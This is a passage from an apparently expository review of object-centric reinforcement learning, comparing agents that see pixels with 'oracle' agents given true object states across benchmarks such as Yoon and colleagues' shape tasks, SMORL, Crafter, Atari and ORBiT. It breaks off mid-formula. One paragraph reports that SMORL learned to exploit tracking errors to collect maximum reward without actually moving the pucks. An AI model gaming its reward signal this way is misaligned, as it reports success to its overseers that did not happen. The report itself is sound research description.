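Four of the tasks take place in a flat world of coloured shapes. The agent is a red ball that starts in the middle of a 64 by 64 pixel image and moves up, down, left or right. In the goal task, it must reach a blue square without touching three other objects. In the pushing task, it must push the blue square past two other objects into a marked area, and it can push only one object at a time.

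The other two flat tasks have no fixed target. The agent sees four objects and has to touch the odd one out. In the first task, the odd one out is the only object without a duplicate. In the second, it is the object with a colour or shape that no other object has. For example, among two green squares, a blue square and a blue triangle, the target in the second task is the triangle, because no other object has its shape. The blue square has no duplicate either, but it shares its colour with the triangle and its shape with the green squares.

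The fifth task uses a simulated robot with three fingers, one of which must touch a blue cube before it touches any other cube. In all five tasks the agent gets a reward only when it succeeds.

The encoders fall into the three families described earlier. Four compress the image into one vector, two divide it into a grid, and five produce a set of object vectors. One of these five is a bank of separate convolutional networks (CNNs, the ordinary kind of image network) that learns from the reward alone. The other four learn to represent objects from a million images of randomly placed shapes before the agent starts its task. They are Slot Attention, a larger version of it, an older method called IODINE, and SLATE. SLATE also uses slot attention, but it reconstructs the image from the slots with a transformer, whereas the original method produces a separate picture from each slot and blends them.

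In the flat world, the oracle receives five numbers per object: one code each for its colour, shape and size, plus two coordinates. These describe the scene almost completely, so this oracle, unlike the one in the kitchen, gets no image.

All the agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that makes successful actions more likely while limiting how much the policy changes in each update. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, and Yoon and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds. They also adjusted some settings for each task and encoder, which is fairer to the pixel agents than tuning the shared network on the oracle, as the kitchen study did.

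### Where slots help

These are the success rates, in percent, of the oracle and seven of the eleven encoders.

| Encoder | Goal | Pushing | Odd object | Odd property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state (oracle) | 97.4 | 79.5 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| SLATE | 98.5 | 78.7 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Slot Attention | 98.3 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 94.7 |
| IODINE | 91.6 | 0.3 | 69.8 | 62.4 |
| Bank of CNNs, reward only | 97.4 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
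| Single CNN, reward only | 98.7 | 78.4 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Grid of CNN features, reward only | 97.6 | 29.1 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Variational autoencoder, pre-trained | 67.4 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 38.7 |

Slots have no special advantage on the goal task until the scene gets crowded. The target is always a blue square, so the agent can learn to find it and avoid everything else, and a single CNN does this as well as the oracle. But with six objects instead of four, the CNN's success rate fell to 74.6%, while SLATE still succeeded in 95.0% of episodes. The variational autoencoder, which compresses the whole image into one vector and learns by reconstructing it, got worse with even fewer objects, falling from 99.9% success with one object to 68.6% with three.

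Even the oracle fails a fifth of the time on the pushing task, partly because the other objects sometimes block every path to the goal area. Only SLATE and the single CNN come close to the oracle's success rate. The CNN has no object vectors, so an agent can perform nearly as well as the oracle on this task without an object-centric representation. The CNN's single vector may still contain the objects' positions, but Yoon and colleagues did not probe it for them.

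The advantage of slots appears in the odd-one-out tasks. The single CNN and the CNN grid do no better than an agent that heads for one of the four objects at random, which would succeed about 25% of the time. Three of the four pre-trained slot and object encoders come within about two points of the oracle. To find the odd one out, the agent has to compare every object with every other. The grid agents also have a transformer that compares all their vectors, yet they fail, so being able to make comparisons isn't enough, and it also matters that each vector represents a whole object.

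The bank of CNNs succeeds on the odd-object task about half the time, perhaps by using only part of the information. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the familiar shapes with new ones, its success rate stayed at about 50%, but when they replaced the colours, it fell to 27%. They suspect that this agent had learned to compare colours and ignore shapes.

SLATE scores higher than the true state on three of the four tasks, but this does not show that it is better. In another evaluation of the ordinary odd-property task in the same study, the order is reversed, with SLATE at 92.7% and the oracle at 94.3%. Differences of a few points are therefore within the noise.

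A small gap can also mean that both agents failed. Yoon and colleagues made the odd-one-out tasks harder by adding colours, shapes and a second size. In the hardest version of the odd-property task, the slot agents, the pixel agent and the oracle all failed to learn the task within 2 million steps, so the gaps between them were small.

### How much depends on easy pictures

Yoon and colleagues chose an environment in which unsupervised encoders can separate the objects. Objects don't overlap in the tasks, and the pre-training images contain all the relevant colours and shapes. The results show what an agent can do with slots once the encoder has found the objects, but give less evidence of how often an encoder would find them in a messier scene.

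Two of the study's own tests relax these conditions. In one, the agent learned the odd-one-out tasks with cyan and pink stars and spoked shapes, none of which had appeared in SLATE's pre-training images, and still reached 96.3% on odd objects and 90.0% on odd properties. SLATE separated the new objects, though it could not redraw them accurately. The policy trained on these objects from the start, which is much easier than meeting new colours after training, where even the oracle performs poorly.

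In the other test, the robot task, SLATE sometimes spread several objects across slots and did not capture the robot's finger accurately. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless report that it learned faster and ended with a higher success rate than the other agents, including the oracle. In their conclusion, they more cautiously call SLATE and the oracle comparable.

The oracle in this task received the position, size and colour of every cube, as well as the robot's joint positions and velocities. The pixel agents received no joint readings and had to work out the finger's position from the image. The oracle had no advantage despite this extra information, which suggests it was bad at learning from its input. The pushing task is a clear example of how that can happen.

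### The same slots under a different network

A slot encoder produces several vectors, but the policy needs a single vector to choose an action, so a pooling layer combines them. For the slot agents in the table above, this layer was a transformer. Yoon and colleagues kept the SLATE encoder but replaced the transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that takes all the slots joined into one long vector. Success on the odd-object task fell from 97.9% to 23.8%, which is what guessing would give.

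The slots contained the same information in both cases. The likely reason for the collapse lies in how an MLP treats its input. Its first layer computes

$$h = \sigma\big(W_1 s_1 + W_2 s_2 + \dots + W_K s_K + b\big)$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the slots, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each position in the list has its own weights. If the blue triangle is in slot 1, $W_1$ processes it, and if it is in slot 4 in the next episode, $W_4$ does. What the network learned about triangles in slot 1 doesn't carry over. Since slots have no fixed order, six objects in six slots can arrive in 720 arrangements, and the MLP has to learn to handle them all. A transformer applies the same weights to every slot, so the order makes no difference.

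SLATE with an MLP still reached 90% on the goal task, where it only had to look for one familiar object in every position. It did not learn to compare all the objects in all possible arrangements within 2 million steps.

Order can't be the whole explanation, though. Yoon and colleagues tried two other pooling layers that ignore order. Deep Sets passes each object vector through the same small network and adds up the results, and a relation network does the same with every pair of objects. The table gives success rates in percent.

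| Task and input | Transformer | Deep Sets | Relation network | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd property, true state | 96.8 | 88.0 | 87.0 | not reported |
| Odd property, SLATE | 98.0 | 51.3 | 15.0 | 22.9 |
| Pushing, true state | 2.7 | 69.7 | 31.7 | 79.5 |
| Pushing, SLATE | 78.7 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 3.0 |

On the odd-property task, the oracle does well with all three order-free layers, while SLATE does well only with the transformer. The oracle's input has one number for colour and another for shape, so a simple network can easily identify which objects are green and which are triangles. In a slot, colour and shape are mixed across 192 numbers, and the network has to separate them before it can compare objects. Only the transformer seems able to do this well. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because Yoon and colleagues chose the number of transformer layers to suit each task but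 took the settings for Deep Sets and the relation network from earlier papers.

On the pushing task, the oracle succeeds in only 2.7% of episodes with a transformer policy, even though it is given the exact position of every object. With an MLP, it succeeds in 79.5%. The main comparison uses the oracle's MLP result but SLATE's transformer result, 78.7%, so the apparent tie is between agents with different policy networks. With transformers for both, SLATE would have led by 76 points, and with MLPs for both, the oracle would have led by about the same amount.

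It is reasonable to give each kind of input the network that suits it best, and this is probably the most useful comparison. But the oracle's score depends on its network as well as its perfect information. A different network can move the score by more than 70 points, so it isn't an upper limit on what perfect information allows.

A test of the four pre-trained object encoders gives further evidence that information can be present and still go unused. Yoon and colleagues trained predictors to recover each object's colour and position from its vector, using images from the pushing task. SLATE and IODINE scored almost the same, with 99.1% and 98.9% for colour and an R² of 0.875 and 0.858 for position. Yet the agent with SLATE solved the task in 78.7% of episodes and the agent with IODINE in 0.3%.

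Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE's slots work well with a transformer because SLATE was pre-trained with a transformer decoder. The pushing results fit this idea, but on the odd-property task, the larger version of Slot Attention, whose decoder is not a transformer, reached 97.0% with a transformer on top. Pushing also has the sparsest reward of the flat tasks, so a small difference in how soon an agent first succeeds by chance could determine whether it learns at all.

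Across the four encoders, accuracy at predicting colour, shape and position was positively correlated with success on some tasks and negatively correlated on others. Cleaner separation of objects, measured against their true outlines, was correlated with lower success on every task. This evidence is weak because there were only four encoders and all of them separated the objects well, but it does count against the kitchen study's suggestion that an agent learns better because its encoding captures more of the oracle's facts.

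### When the encoding also supplies the reward

The gap was much larger in an earlier study, *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020), which trained a simulated robot arm to move pucks around a table. The agent, SMORL, gets no reward from the simulator. During training, it sets its own goals by choosing a puck it has detected and a random place to move it to. At test time, it receives a picture of the desired arrangement and tries to move the pucks into place one at a time.

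SMORL's encoder, SCALOR, learns without labels and describes each detected object in a format close to that of a particle. The agent computes its own reward from the explicit fields:

$$r = -\lVert z^{\text{where}}_{k} - z^{\text{where}}_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

Here $k$ is the detected object that looks most like the goal object, and the "where" vectors hold position and size. The reward rises towards zero as the puck nears its target. If no detected object looks enough like the goal object, the agent gets a fixed penalty.

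If SCALOR misplaces a puck, the agent acts on the wrong position and also learns from the wrong reward. Zadaianchuk and colleagues first identified the goal puck by using SCALOR's tracking of objects from frame to frame. The agent learned to exploit tracking mistakes and collected the maximum reward without making the corresponding change on the table, so they switched to matching by appearance. In the kitchen and in Yoon and colleagues' tasks, the simulator supplies the reward, so a bad encoding can't corrupt it.

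The study includes two oracles. One uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, and receives the coordinates of all the objects in a single vector. The other is SMORL, which receives an identity code for each object and the true coordinates of the objects and the arm instead of SCALOR's output. With two pucks, the oracles did about equally well. With three or four, the SAC oracle failed to rearrange any of them, while the SMORL oracle still could.

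Both oracles had exact coordinates, so the difference must come from how they used them. The plain-vector oracle tried to bring all the pucks into place at once, while SMORL moves one at a time, using an attention mechanism to pick out the current puck. As with the pushing task, how useful the true state is depends on the method that learns from it.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared SMORL from pixels with the plain-vector oracle on tasks with one and two pucks. Over five seeds, they found the pixel agent "significantly worse" and plotted the gap as distance from the goal positions. They suspect that SCALOR's trouble with hidden objects is one cause, since the arm can block the camera's view of a puck. Missed detections, noisy positions and mistakes in matching pucks to goals may also contribute. The researchers didn't test these causes separately.

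When the pucks started in random places, SMORL beat two earlier pixel methods that encode the whole scene as one vector. So object vectors helped, but not enough to make up for the errors in them. The choice of oracle also matters. If the comparison had been extended to four pucks, a pixel agent could have matched the plain-vector oracle without moving any of them.

### Learned categories in Crafter

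Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent learns better if it knows which objects are of the same kind. To identify these kinds, their agent, OCARL, uses an unsupervised detector to find objects in images collected by a random policy, and a clustering algorithm to sort the objects' image patches into groups. During training, the agent's encoder must predict the group of whatever is at each place in the image. A separate small network for each group then processes that group's objects.

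Yi and colleagues used two test worlds, one of which was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, with 18 kinds of object and terrain. The game provides a true label for each, but no agent in the study received these labels. The researchers used the labels only to count how often each kind appeared in the detector's training images. Diamonds appeared about once in 400 images, and furnaces never appeared.

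The learned categories matched the true ones poorly. OCARL used eight groups for the 18 kinds of object, so some groups mixed different kinds, and the detector missed several kinds. It missed the player because the player always stands in the centre of the picture, and the detector treats things that never move as background.

OCARL still did much better than the agents it was compared with. Crafter's score combines success rates on 22 achievements and gives extra weight to hard ones. After 25 million steps, OCARL scored 12.31, an attention-based agent without object discovery scored 4.22, and a version of SMORL scored 3.94. That version used a different object detector from the original and had no goals to direct its attention, so its low score is weak evidence of how SMORL as published would perform.

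The simulator's labels would have made it easy to train an oracle agent on the 18 true categories. Comparing OCARL with that agent would show how much the merged groups and missing objects lower OCARL's score. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether OCARL is close to the best score that category information allows in Crafter or far below it.

Yi and colleagues partly filled this gap with a test in a simpler game called Hunter, which has only four kinds of object. OCARL's learned categories were all correct there. The researchers hid each detected object from the agent's category system with a fixed probability and retrained the agent. Its performance declined as they hid more objects, but it generally stayed above that of the agent with no object discovery. OCARL can tolerate missing objects because it still receives the image and uses the categories mainly as a training signal. SMORL's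 policy receives only the detected objects, so any object the detector misses is absent from its input.

In Hunter, the agent should catch cows and shoot zombies. Yi and colleagues took a trained agent and replaced its zombie network with its background network. In a game with four zombies and no cows, its average return fell from 8.27 to 1.17. In a game with four cows and no zombies, it hardly changed, from 8.29 to 8.13. Replacing the cow network had the opposite but weaker effect, with the return in the four-cow game falling to 4.90. The agent therefore used the learned categories to choose its behaviour, which comparing scores alone could not have shown.

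### World models without an oracle

Recent work has moved towards world models, which let the agent practise on predicted experience. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2025) predicts how each slot will change after an action, and trains the policy entirely on these predictions. It was tested with a simulated robot arm on reaching, pushing and picking up blocks. In one set of tasks the target is red, and in the other it is the object whose colour differs from the rest, similar to the task in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark.

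The main comparison tests SOLD against two leading world-model agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and a version of SOLD with an ordinary image encoder. It does not include an oracle. These are some of the final success rates, in percent, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Task | SOLD, red target | SOLD, odd one out | DreamerV3, red target | DreamerV3, odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97.9 ± 0 | 91.8 ± 1 | 87.4 ± 1 | 14.6 ± 6 |
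| Push | 82.8 ± 2 | 80.6 ± 5 | 97.1 ± 1 | 70.0 ± 5 |
| Pick up | 85.8 ± 7 | 56.4 ± 25 | 96.7 ± 1 | 33.9 ± 36 |

The results resemble those in the 2D environment. Object vectors help most when the agent has to compare objects, while DreamerV3 does better than SOLD at pushing and picking up when the target is simply red. On the odd-one-out tasks, SOLD averaged 74.6%, compared with 6.9% for a version with an ordinary encoder.

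The red-target tasks can partly substitute for an oracle, because the arm has to make much the same movements and the target is easier to identify. By this measure, having to find the odd one out lowers SOLD's score by about 6 points at reaching, 2 at pushing and 29 at picking up. The comparison is rough because the red-target scenes contain zero to four distractors, while the odd-one-out scenes always have at least three objects, and the results for picking up vary widely between seeds. Testing an oracle agent on the same tasks would distinguish failures to find the right block from failures to grasp it.

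SOLD also showed a weakness in pre-training on random behaviour. A robot arm that moves at random almost never lifts a block, so the encoder's pre-training images rarely showed one in the air. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the encoder after pre-training, the block dissolved in the reconstructed image as the arm lifted it. Continuing to train the encoder alongside the agent solved the problem. Yoon and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark because random images or random actions already cover the situations that a successful agent meets, which they name as a limit of their study.

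In *Objects Matter*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) had a person outline the key objects in six frames of each Atari game. Cutie, a vision model already trained on other video, then tracked those objects through the game and represented each one as a vector of 2,048 numbers. Their agent, OC-STORM, receives these vectors along with the ordinary image and does not read the game's memory.

The outlines give OC-STORM part of the information an oracle would have. In Pong, for example, the researchers specify in advance the three objects to follow, the two paddles and the ball, but the agent still has to infer their positions and movements from Cutie's vectors. It falls between a pure pixel agent and an oracle, rather like the kitchen agents with their boxes.

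OC-STORM scored higher than STORM, the same kind of world model without the object vectors, on 18 of 26 Atari games. Each agent had 100,000 steps per game, or a little under two hours of play. The comparison measures how much object vectors add to image input. Measuring the gap to the true state would require an agent trained on the objects' true positions from the game's memory. Zhang and colleagues also report that a 2024 system by Nakano and colleagues, which added slot attention to STORM, outperformed STORM on Yoon and colleagues' benchmark, where an oracle's scores are available for comparison.

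### The measured gaps

The table lists the comparisons that include an oracle. The gap is the oracle's success rate minus the pixel agent's, in percentage points, so a negative gap means the pixel agent did better. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the pixel agent is the one with SLATE.

| Study | What the oracle received | Task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | 14 facts per object, plus the image | Eight kitchen tasks | −1.7 to 6.0 |
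| Zadaianchuk and colleagues | Coordinates of all objects | Moving one or two pucks | Oracle clearly ahead (plotted as distance) |
| Yoon and colleagues | Colour, shape, size and position | Reaching a blue square | −1.1 |
| | | Finding the odd object | −0.6 |
| | | Finding the odd property | −1.2 |
| | | Pushing, best network for each | 0.8 |
| | | Pushing, transformer for both | −76.0 |
| | | Pushing, MLP for both | 76.5 |
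| | Position, size and colour of cubes, plus joint positions and velocities | Touching a cube with a robot finger | None in the oracle's favour (plotted) |

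## Experiments that change what the oracle is told

In the pushing task, an oracle agent that knew every object's exact position succeeded in 2.7% of episodes with one network and 79.5% with another. Researchers still often treat an oracle's score as the best possible performance. For example, *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels* (2024) uses oracle algorithms that know the objects' locations and dynamics to "define the upper-bound performance".

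There is a sound argument behind this assumption. Let $s$ be the complete state of the simulator, $g(s)$ the image that the simulator draws from it, and $J$ the expected reward of a policy. Then

$$\max_{\pi} J\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} J\big(\pi(\cdot \mid g(s))\big)$$

An agent that knows the complete state could work out the image and act as the best pixel agent would, so the best possible policy with the state is at least as good as the best possible policy with pixels. An actual oracle can still score worse than a pixel agent, because training often stops well short of the best policy and most oracles receive only part of the state. Several studies have changed the oracle's input and measured how its score changed.

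### Measuring positions from the player

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 13 Atari games with object states from the games' memory. Each object came with its type, its position and its velocity. Half of the object-based agents received absolute coordinates, which count from a fixed corner of the screen. The other half received coordinates relative to an anchor object, usually the one the player controls:

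$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_{\text{anchor}}$$

In the game Asterix, the player moves between platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. Suppose Asterix is in row 1, column 0, and a cauldron is in row 1, column 5. The cauldron's relative position is (1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5), which means the same row, five columns to the right. Later, Asterix is at (3, 4) and a cauldron is at (3, 9), so the relative position is again (0, 5) and Asterix should again move right. The agent with relative coordinates can learn this once, while the agent with absolute coordinates receives different numbers each time and may have to learn the response separately for every platform.

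This change adds no information, because the relative coordinates are computed from the absolute ones by subtraction. It also removes the player's absolute position, since the player's coordinates are now always (0, 0). An agent can often recover that position from a landmark, an object that never moves. If the landmark is at $p_L$, its relative position is $p_L - p_{\text{anchor}}$, so an agent that has learned $p_L$ can work out the player's position, $p_{\text{anchor}}$. Derstroff and colleagues note that most of their environments contain such landmarks.

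All agents learned with PPO for 40 million frames, with five random seeds each. To compare games with very different scoring, the study uses the human-normalised score,

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{|S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}|}$$

which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human player. The overall score is the mean of the middle half of the results, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters.

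| Input | Network | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | CNN | 0.69 |
| Objects, absolute coordinates | Transformer | 0.54 |
| Objects, relative coordinates | Transformer | 1.10 |
| Objects, absolute coordinates | MLP | 0.62 |
| Objects, relative coordinates | MLP | 0.77 |

The transformer's score doubles when it receives relative instead of absolute coordinates, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.49 to 0.63. Derstroff and colleagues call the version with relative coordinates ORBiT. The pixel agent beats the oracle with absolute coordinates by 0.15 but trails the one with relative coordinates by 0.41. The pixel agent is the same in both comparisons, so the size and even the direction of the performance gap depend on how the researchers represent the objects' positions.

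The MLP gains much less, 0.15. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that a transformer can attend to each object's relative position and combine the results, while an MLP receives one long list and has to relearn the relations. The MLP may also gain less because its first layer can already do the subtraction, by giving the cauldron's position a positive weight and the player's a negative one. The transformer's first layer processes each object separately, so the network has to learn to combine the two positions through attention.

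### Results for individual games

The average conceals large differences between games. These are mean scores over the five seeds.

| Game | Pixels, CNN | Absolute, transformer | Relative, transformer | Absolute, MLP | Relative, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,800 | 10,848 | 213,542 | 1,226 | 1,265 |
| Boxing | 92 | −11 | 90 | 93 | 91 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,907 | 217 | 2,449 | 2,399 | 3,643 |
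| Amidar | 578 | 105 | 195 | 255 | 347 |
| Pong | 17 | 18 | 13 | 18 | 18 |

In Asterix, relative coordinates raise the transformer's score about twentyfold, though with a standard deviation of about 126,000. Derstroff and colleagues use this game to explain why relative coordinates help, but their explanation can't be complete, because the MLP's score hardly changes.

In Boxing, the transformer loses with absolute coordinates, but the MLP scores 93 with the same ones, so the coordinates alone don't explain the loss either. In Pong, the transformer does slightly worse with relative coordinates than with absolute ones, and Derstroff and colleagues suspect this is because it lacks the absolute positions. But the MLP scores 18 with relative coordinates, so they contain enough information to play well.

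The pixel agent has a higher mean score than ORBiT in eight of the 13 games, although some of the differences are small, so even ORBiT isn't an upper bound. ORBiT's lower score in Ms. Pac-Man could be because the object list leaves out the maze walls, but agents in another study, described below, beat a pixel agent at the same game without seeing the walls.

Derstroff and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work and didn't tune them for any agent. This treats the agents equally, but the settings may suit some of them better than others. Tuning might have raised the absolute transformer's 0.54, so the results apply to one set of training conditions and don't show how well each format could do.

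### Choosing the anchor

The Atari results test only shifts in position, because the player objects have no heading that matters. Derstroff and colleagues therefore built a game called Tag, in which the player steers around a square arena and tries to catch a moving target among five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. Here the relative coordinates also take the anchor's heading $\theta_a$ into account:

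$$x' = (x - x_a)\cos\theta_a + (y - y_a)\sin\theta_a$$
$$y' = -(x - x_a)\sin\theta_a + (y - y_a)\cos\theta_a$$

If the player is at (2, 3) facing up and the target is at (2, 7), then $x' = 4$ and $y' = 0$, so the target is four units ahead. A target at (9, 1) has the same $x'$ and $y'$ for a player at (5, 1) facing right.

The researchers trained the same transformer with four different anchors and counted how many times it caught the target in 500 steps.

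| Coordinates | Catches |
|---|---|
| Relative to the player | 22.4 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 |
| Relative to a fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 |
| Absolute | 1.8 |

This is stronger evidence than the Atari scores that the format matters. All four relative versions describe where the objects are in relation to one another, and a network could in principle convert any of them into any other. But depending on the version, the agent catches the target either more than 20 times or hardly at all.

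Coordinates relative to a fixed landmark don't change if the whole scene shifts, the property that Derstroff and colleagues emphasise in Atari, but the agent does no better with them than with absolute coordinates. The benefit of relative coordinates seems to come from measuring from an object that matters to the next decision.

A person has to choose the anchor object. In Atari it was usually the player's object, but in a table football game, where the agent controls eleven figures, the researchers chose the ball. In that game, ORBiT conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals against the same transformer with absolute coordinates. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the human knowledge of the game used to choose the anchor. A pixel agent gets no such help, so comparing it with ORBiT measures the combined effect of this knowledge and the true object states.

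### Lists and pictures of the same objects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling an agent where the objects are, all produced by the same object extractor. One input was a list of object properties. The others were images with the background removed, which showed the objects as they appear on the screen, as white boxes, as boxes shaded by category, or in separate planes, with one image per category. The agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames, with three seeds per input.

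In ordinary Pong, every agent scored the maximum of 21, including one trained on the full image. Blüml and colleagues then tested them, without further training, in the altered game whose opponent stands still after returning the ball. The agent that saw the objects as they appear on the screen scored 20.0, and the agent with planes scored 12.4. The agent with the full image fell to −4.4, and the agent with the list of properties fell to −21, the lowest possible score.

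The agent with the list received the ball's exact position, but it had apparently learned to follow the opponent's paddle anyway, as pixel agents had in earlier tests. An oracle can learn this kind of shortcut because accurate inputs can be correlated with one another too. In ordinary Pong, the reward is much the same whether the agent follows the ball or the paddle.

The list covered only the last two frames, while the pictures covered four, so the inputs differed in more than format. But the later study by Derstroff and colleagues also suggests that format matters. When they hid the opponent, the scores of agents with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to about −20, whichever network they used. With relative coordinates, the transformer's score went from 13 to 14 and the MLP's stayed at 18. Agents can therefore learn a sound Pong policy from a list of numbers, and measuring positions from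 the player's paddle seems to make this easier.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents with pictures of the objects scored between 4,549 and 7,188, compared with 3,174 for the agent with the full image, even though their input contained no maze. Leaving a fact out of an oracle's input may not lower its score until that fact changes. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river, removing the river from the input made almost no difference to the score, evidently because the agents had learned its course by playing. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the agents that couldn't see it dropped from about 8,000 points to between 2,705 and 2,932, while the agent with the full image still scored 6,689.

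### Colours the oracle has never seen

Yoon and colleagues found a similar weakness in their odd-one-out tasks. They trained agents with blue and green objects, then replaced green with pink, and later also blue with cyan, without retraining the agents. The agents still had to touch the object that differed from the rest. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Encoder | Odd object, no new colour | One new | Two new | Odd property, no new colour | One new | Two new |
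|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state (oracle) | 93.3 | 48.0 | 18.3 | 94.3 | 66.3 | 29.3 |
| SLATE | 95.0 | 63.7 | 64.7 | 92.7 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Slot Attention | 93.7 | 60.0 | 37.7 | 92.0 | 51.3 | 35.7 |
| Slot Attention, larger | 93.0 | 92.3 | 65.0 | 95.7 | 45.3 | 44.3 |
| IODINE | 70.0 | 61.7 | 28.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 32.0 |

With two new colours, the oracle does about as well as an agent that picks one of the four objects at random. Yoon and colleagues give the oracle's success rate after the change as 2 to 30%, but their detailed results for two new colours are 18.3% and 29.3%. SLATE, which learns its slots, still succeeds about 60% of the time. However, with one new colour in the odd-property task, all four slot encoders do worse than the oracle.

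The likely cause is the way the oracle receives colours. Each colour is an integer that gives its place in the list blue, green, yellow, red, cyan, pink, brown. If the count starts at 0, the agent was trained only on 0 and 1 and then tested on 4 and 5. It could have handled the new values if it had learned to check whether two numbers are equal, but nothing in training favoured that over learning how to respond to 0 and to 1, which would not work for 4 and 5.

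Slots are computed from the image, so a new colour can produce a vector similar to that of a colour from the agent's training. Cyan and pink were new to the encoders as well as the agents. Yoon and colleagues also tested SLATE with red and yellow, which were in its encoder's pre-training data but not in the agent's training. Success on the odd-property task was 56.7%, no better than the 59.0% with cyan and pink, so SLATE's advantage doesn't seem to depend on pre-training the encoder on the colours.

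Encoding colours differently might have helped the oracle. A separate on-off input for each colour wouldn't be enough, because the weights for pink would be untrained. Red, green and blue values would at least preserve the similarity between colours. Yoon and colleagues gave the oracle these values in their robot task but not in the odd-one-out tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the fall they would prevent.

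New shapes, which the oracle also receives as integers, had a similar effect. With two new shapes, the oracle's success rate fell to 21.3% for odd objects and 15.3% for odd properties, while the slot encoders stayed between 44.7% and 62.7%. But when the task was to reach a blue square, adding three new colours among the other objects lowered the oracle's success rate only from 95.3% to 93.0%. That agent doesn't need to compare the new colours with anything, because its target never changes.

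### Taking facts away

Other studies have varied how much the oracle is told. In the kitchen, Carvalho and colleagues found that an oracle given only the objects' categories failed at the harder tasks. In an early example, *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), agents in the shooting game Doom received the ordinary first-person view and a map built from the game's true data. Without a map, the agent earned a reward of 3 to 4. A map of the walls and the player's position almost doubled this, and adding the objects that the agent had seen raised it to 10. Much of the benefit therefore came from facts about the room, which a list of objects would leave out.

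More detailed information doesn't always help, at least at first. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) used the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps across ice floes to build an igloo. They gave one agent the game image and eight masks, each marking where one category of object was on the screen. The masks came from simple rules about colour and location rather than from the game's memory, but these rules can identify each category because it has its own colours and area. Another agent received the image and a single mask that combined all the moving objects.

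An oracle's rank can depend on when the agents are compared. After the equivalent of one day of human play, the agent with the combined mask averaged 4,426 points. The agent with separate masks averaged 2,352, about the same as the agent with only the image, which averaged 2,443. After seven days, the agent with separate masks averaged 14,277 points and the agent with the combined mask 13,169, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. Both scored well above the agent with only the image, which averaged 9,748.

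Davidson and Lake also blanked out one mask at a time in agents that had already trained with all eight. Scores collapsed without the masks for the player, the land, the ice floes or the igloo, even when the agent could still see these things in the image. Blanking the mask for the edible animals, which are worth bonus points, raised the median score of the agent that received only masks. Davidson and Lake suggest that the animals had distracted it from finishing levels, which earns more in the long run. Suddenly emptying a mask may confuse an agent in a way that training without the mask would not, which makes the falls in score harder to interpret and the rise more surprising.

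### What a fair comparison has to report

A study that compares a pixel agent with an oracle should list the facts the oracle receives and any relevant ones it doesn't, such as the walls of a maze. It should also describe how those facts are encoded in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the encoding. "Position" could mean absolute coordinates or coordinates relative to the player, and "colour" could mean an arbitrary integer or a mixture of red, green and blue. The number of frames matters too, because an agent can't work out a ball's speed from a single position.

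The study should name the network that reads these facts and, ideally, try several. The comparison would be misleading if the pixel agent had a network that suited it and the oracle had one that was merely compatible. If the pixel agent has an extra training task, as LOAD did when it scored above 100% on two kitchen tasks, the oracle should have a comparable one.

Tuning can favour one agent over another, so a fair study would give every agent the same number of tuning attempts and report that number. Testing the agents in altered scenes would also reveal differences like the one in Pong, where all the agents scored the same until the opponent stopped moving.

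Even a careful comparison measures only the best oracle the researchers managed to train, and a better one might score higher. If an oracle that receives the complete state beats the pixel agent by 20 points, then perfect information can raise the score on that task by at least 20 points, apart from random variation between runs. If the pixel agent matches the oracle, there may still be a great deal of room for improvement.

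## Decoding object facts from trained agents and world models

Task scores depend heavily on how researchers build the oracle, so they are weak evidence of which facts a pixel agent has encoded. Probes test this more directly. In the kitchen, they recovered most of the facts tested from LOAD's encoder, but that study covered one room and had no untrained encoder for comparison. Other researchers have probed Atari encoders, world models, robot vision systems and navigation agents, some with better baselines.

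### The standard procedure

In most of these studies, researchers follow much the same procedure as Anand and colleagues. They freeze the network, fit a probe to one layer's activations on frames with true labels, and score the probe on unseen frames. They then repeat the test with baselines that should score poorly.

The policy that collects the frames determines which situations the probe covers. Frames from a random player rarely show the later parts of a game, and few frames from a skilled player show mistakes. Anand and colleagues collected one set of Atari frames with random players and another with a trained agent that took a random action one time in five.

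For a fact with a continuous value, such as a ball's position, a common probe is ridge regression. With activations $z_t$ and true values $y_t$, it finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

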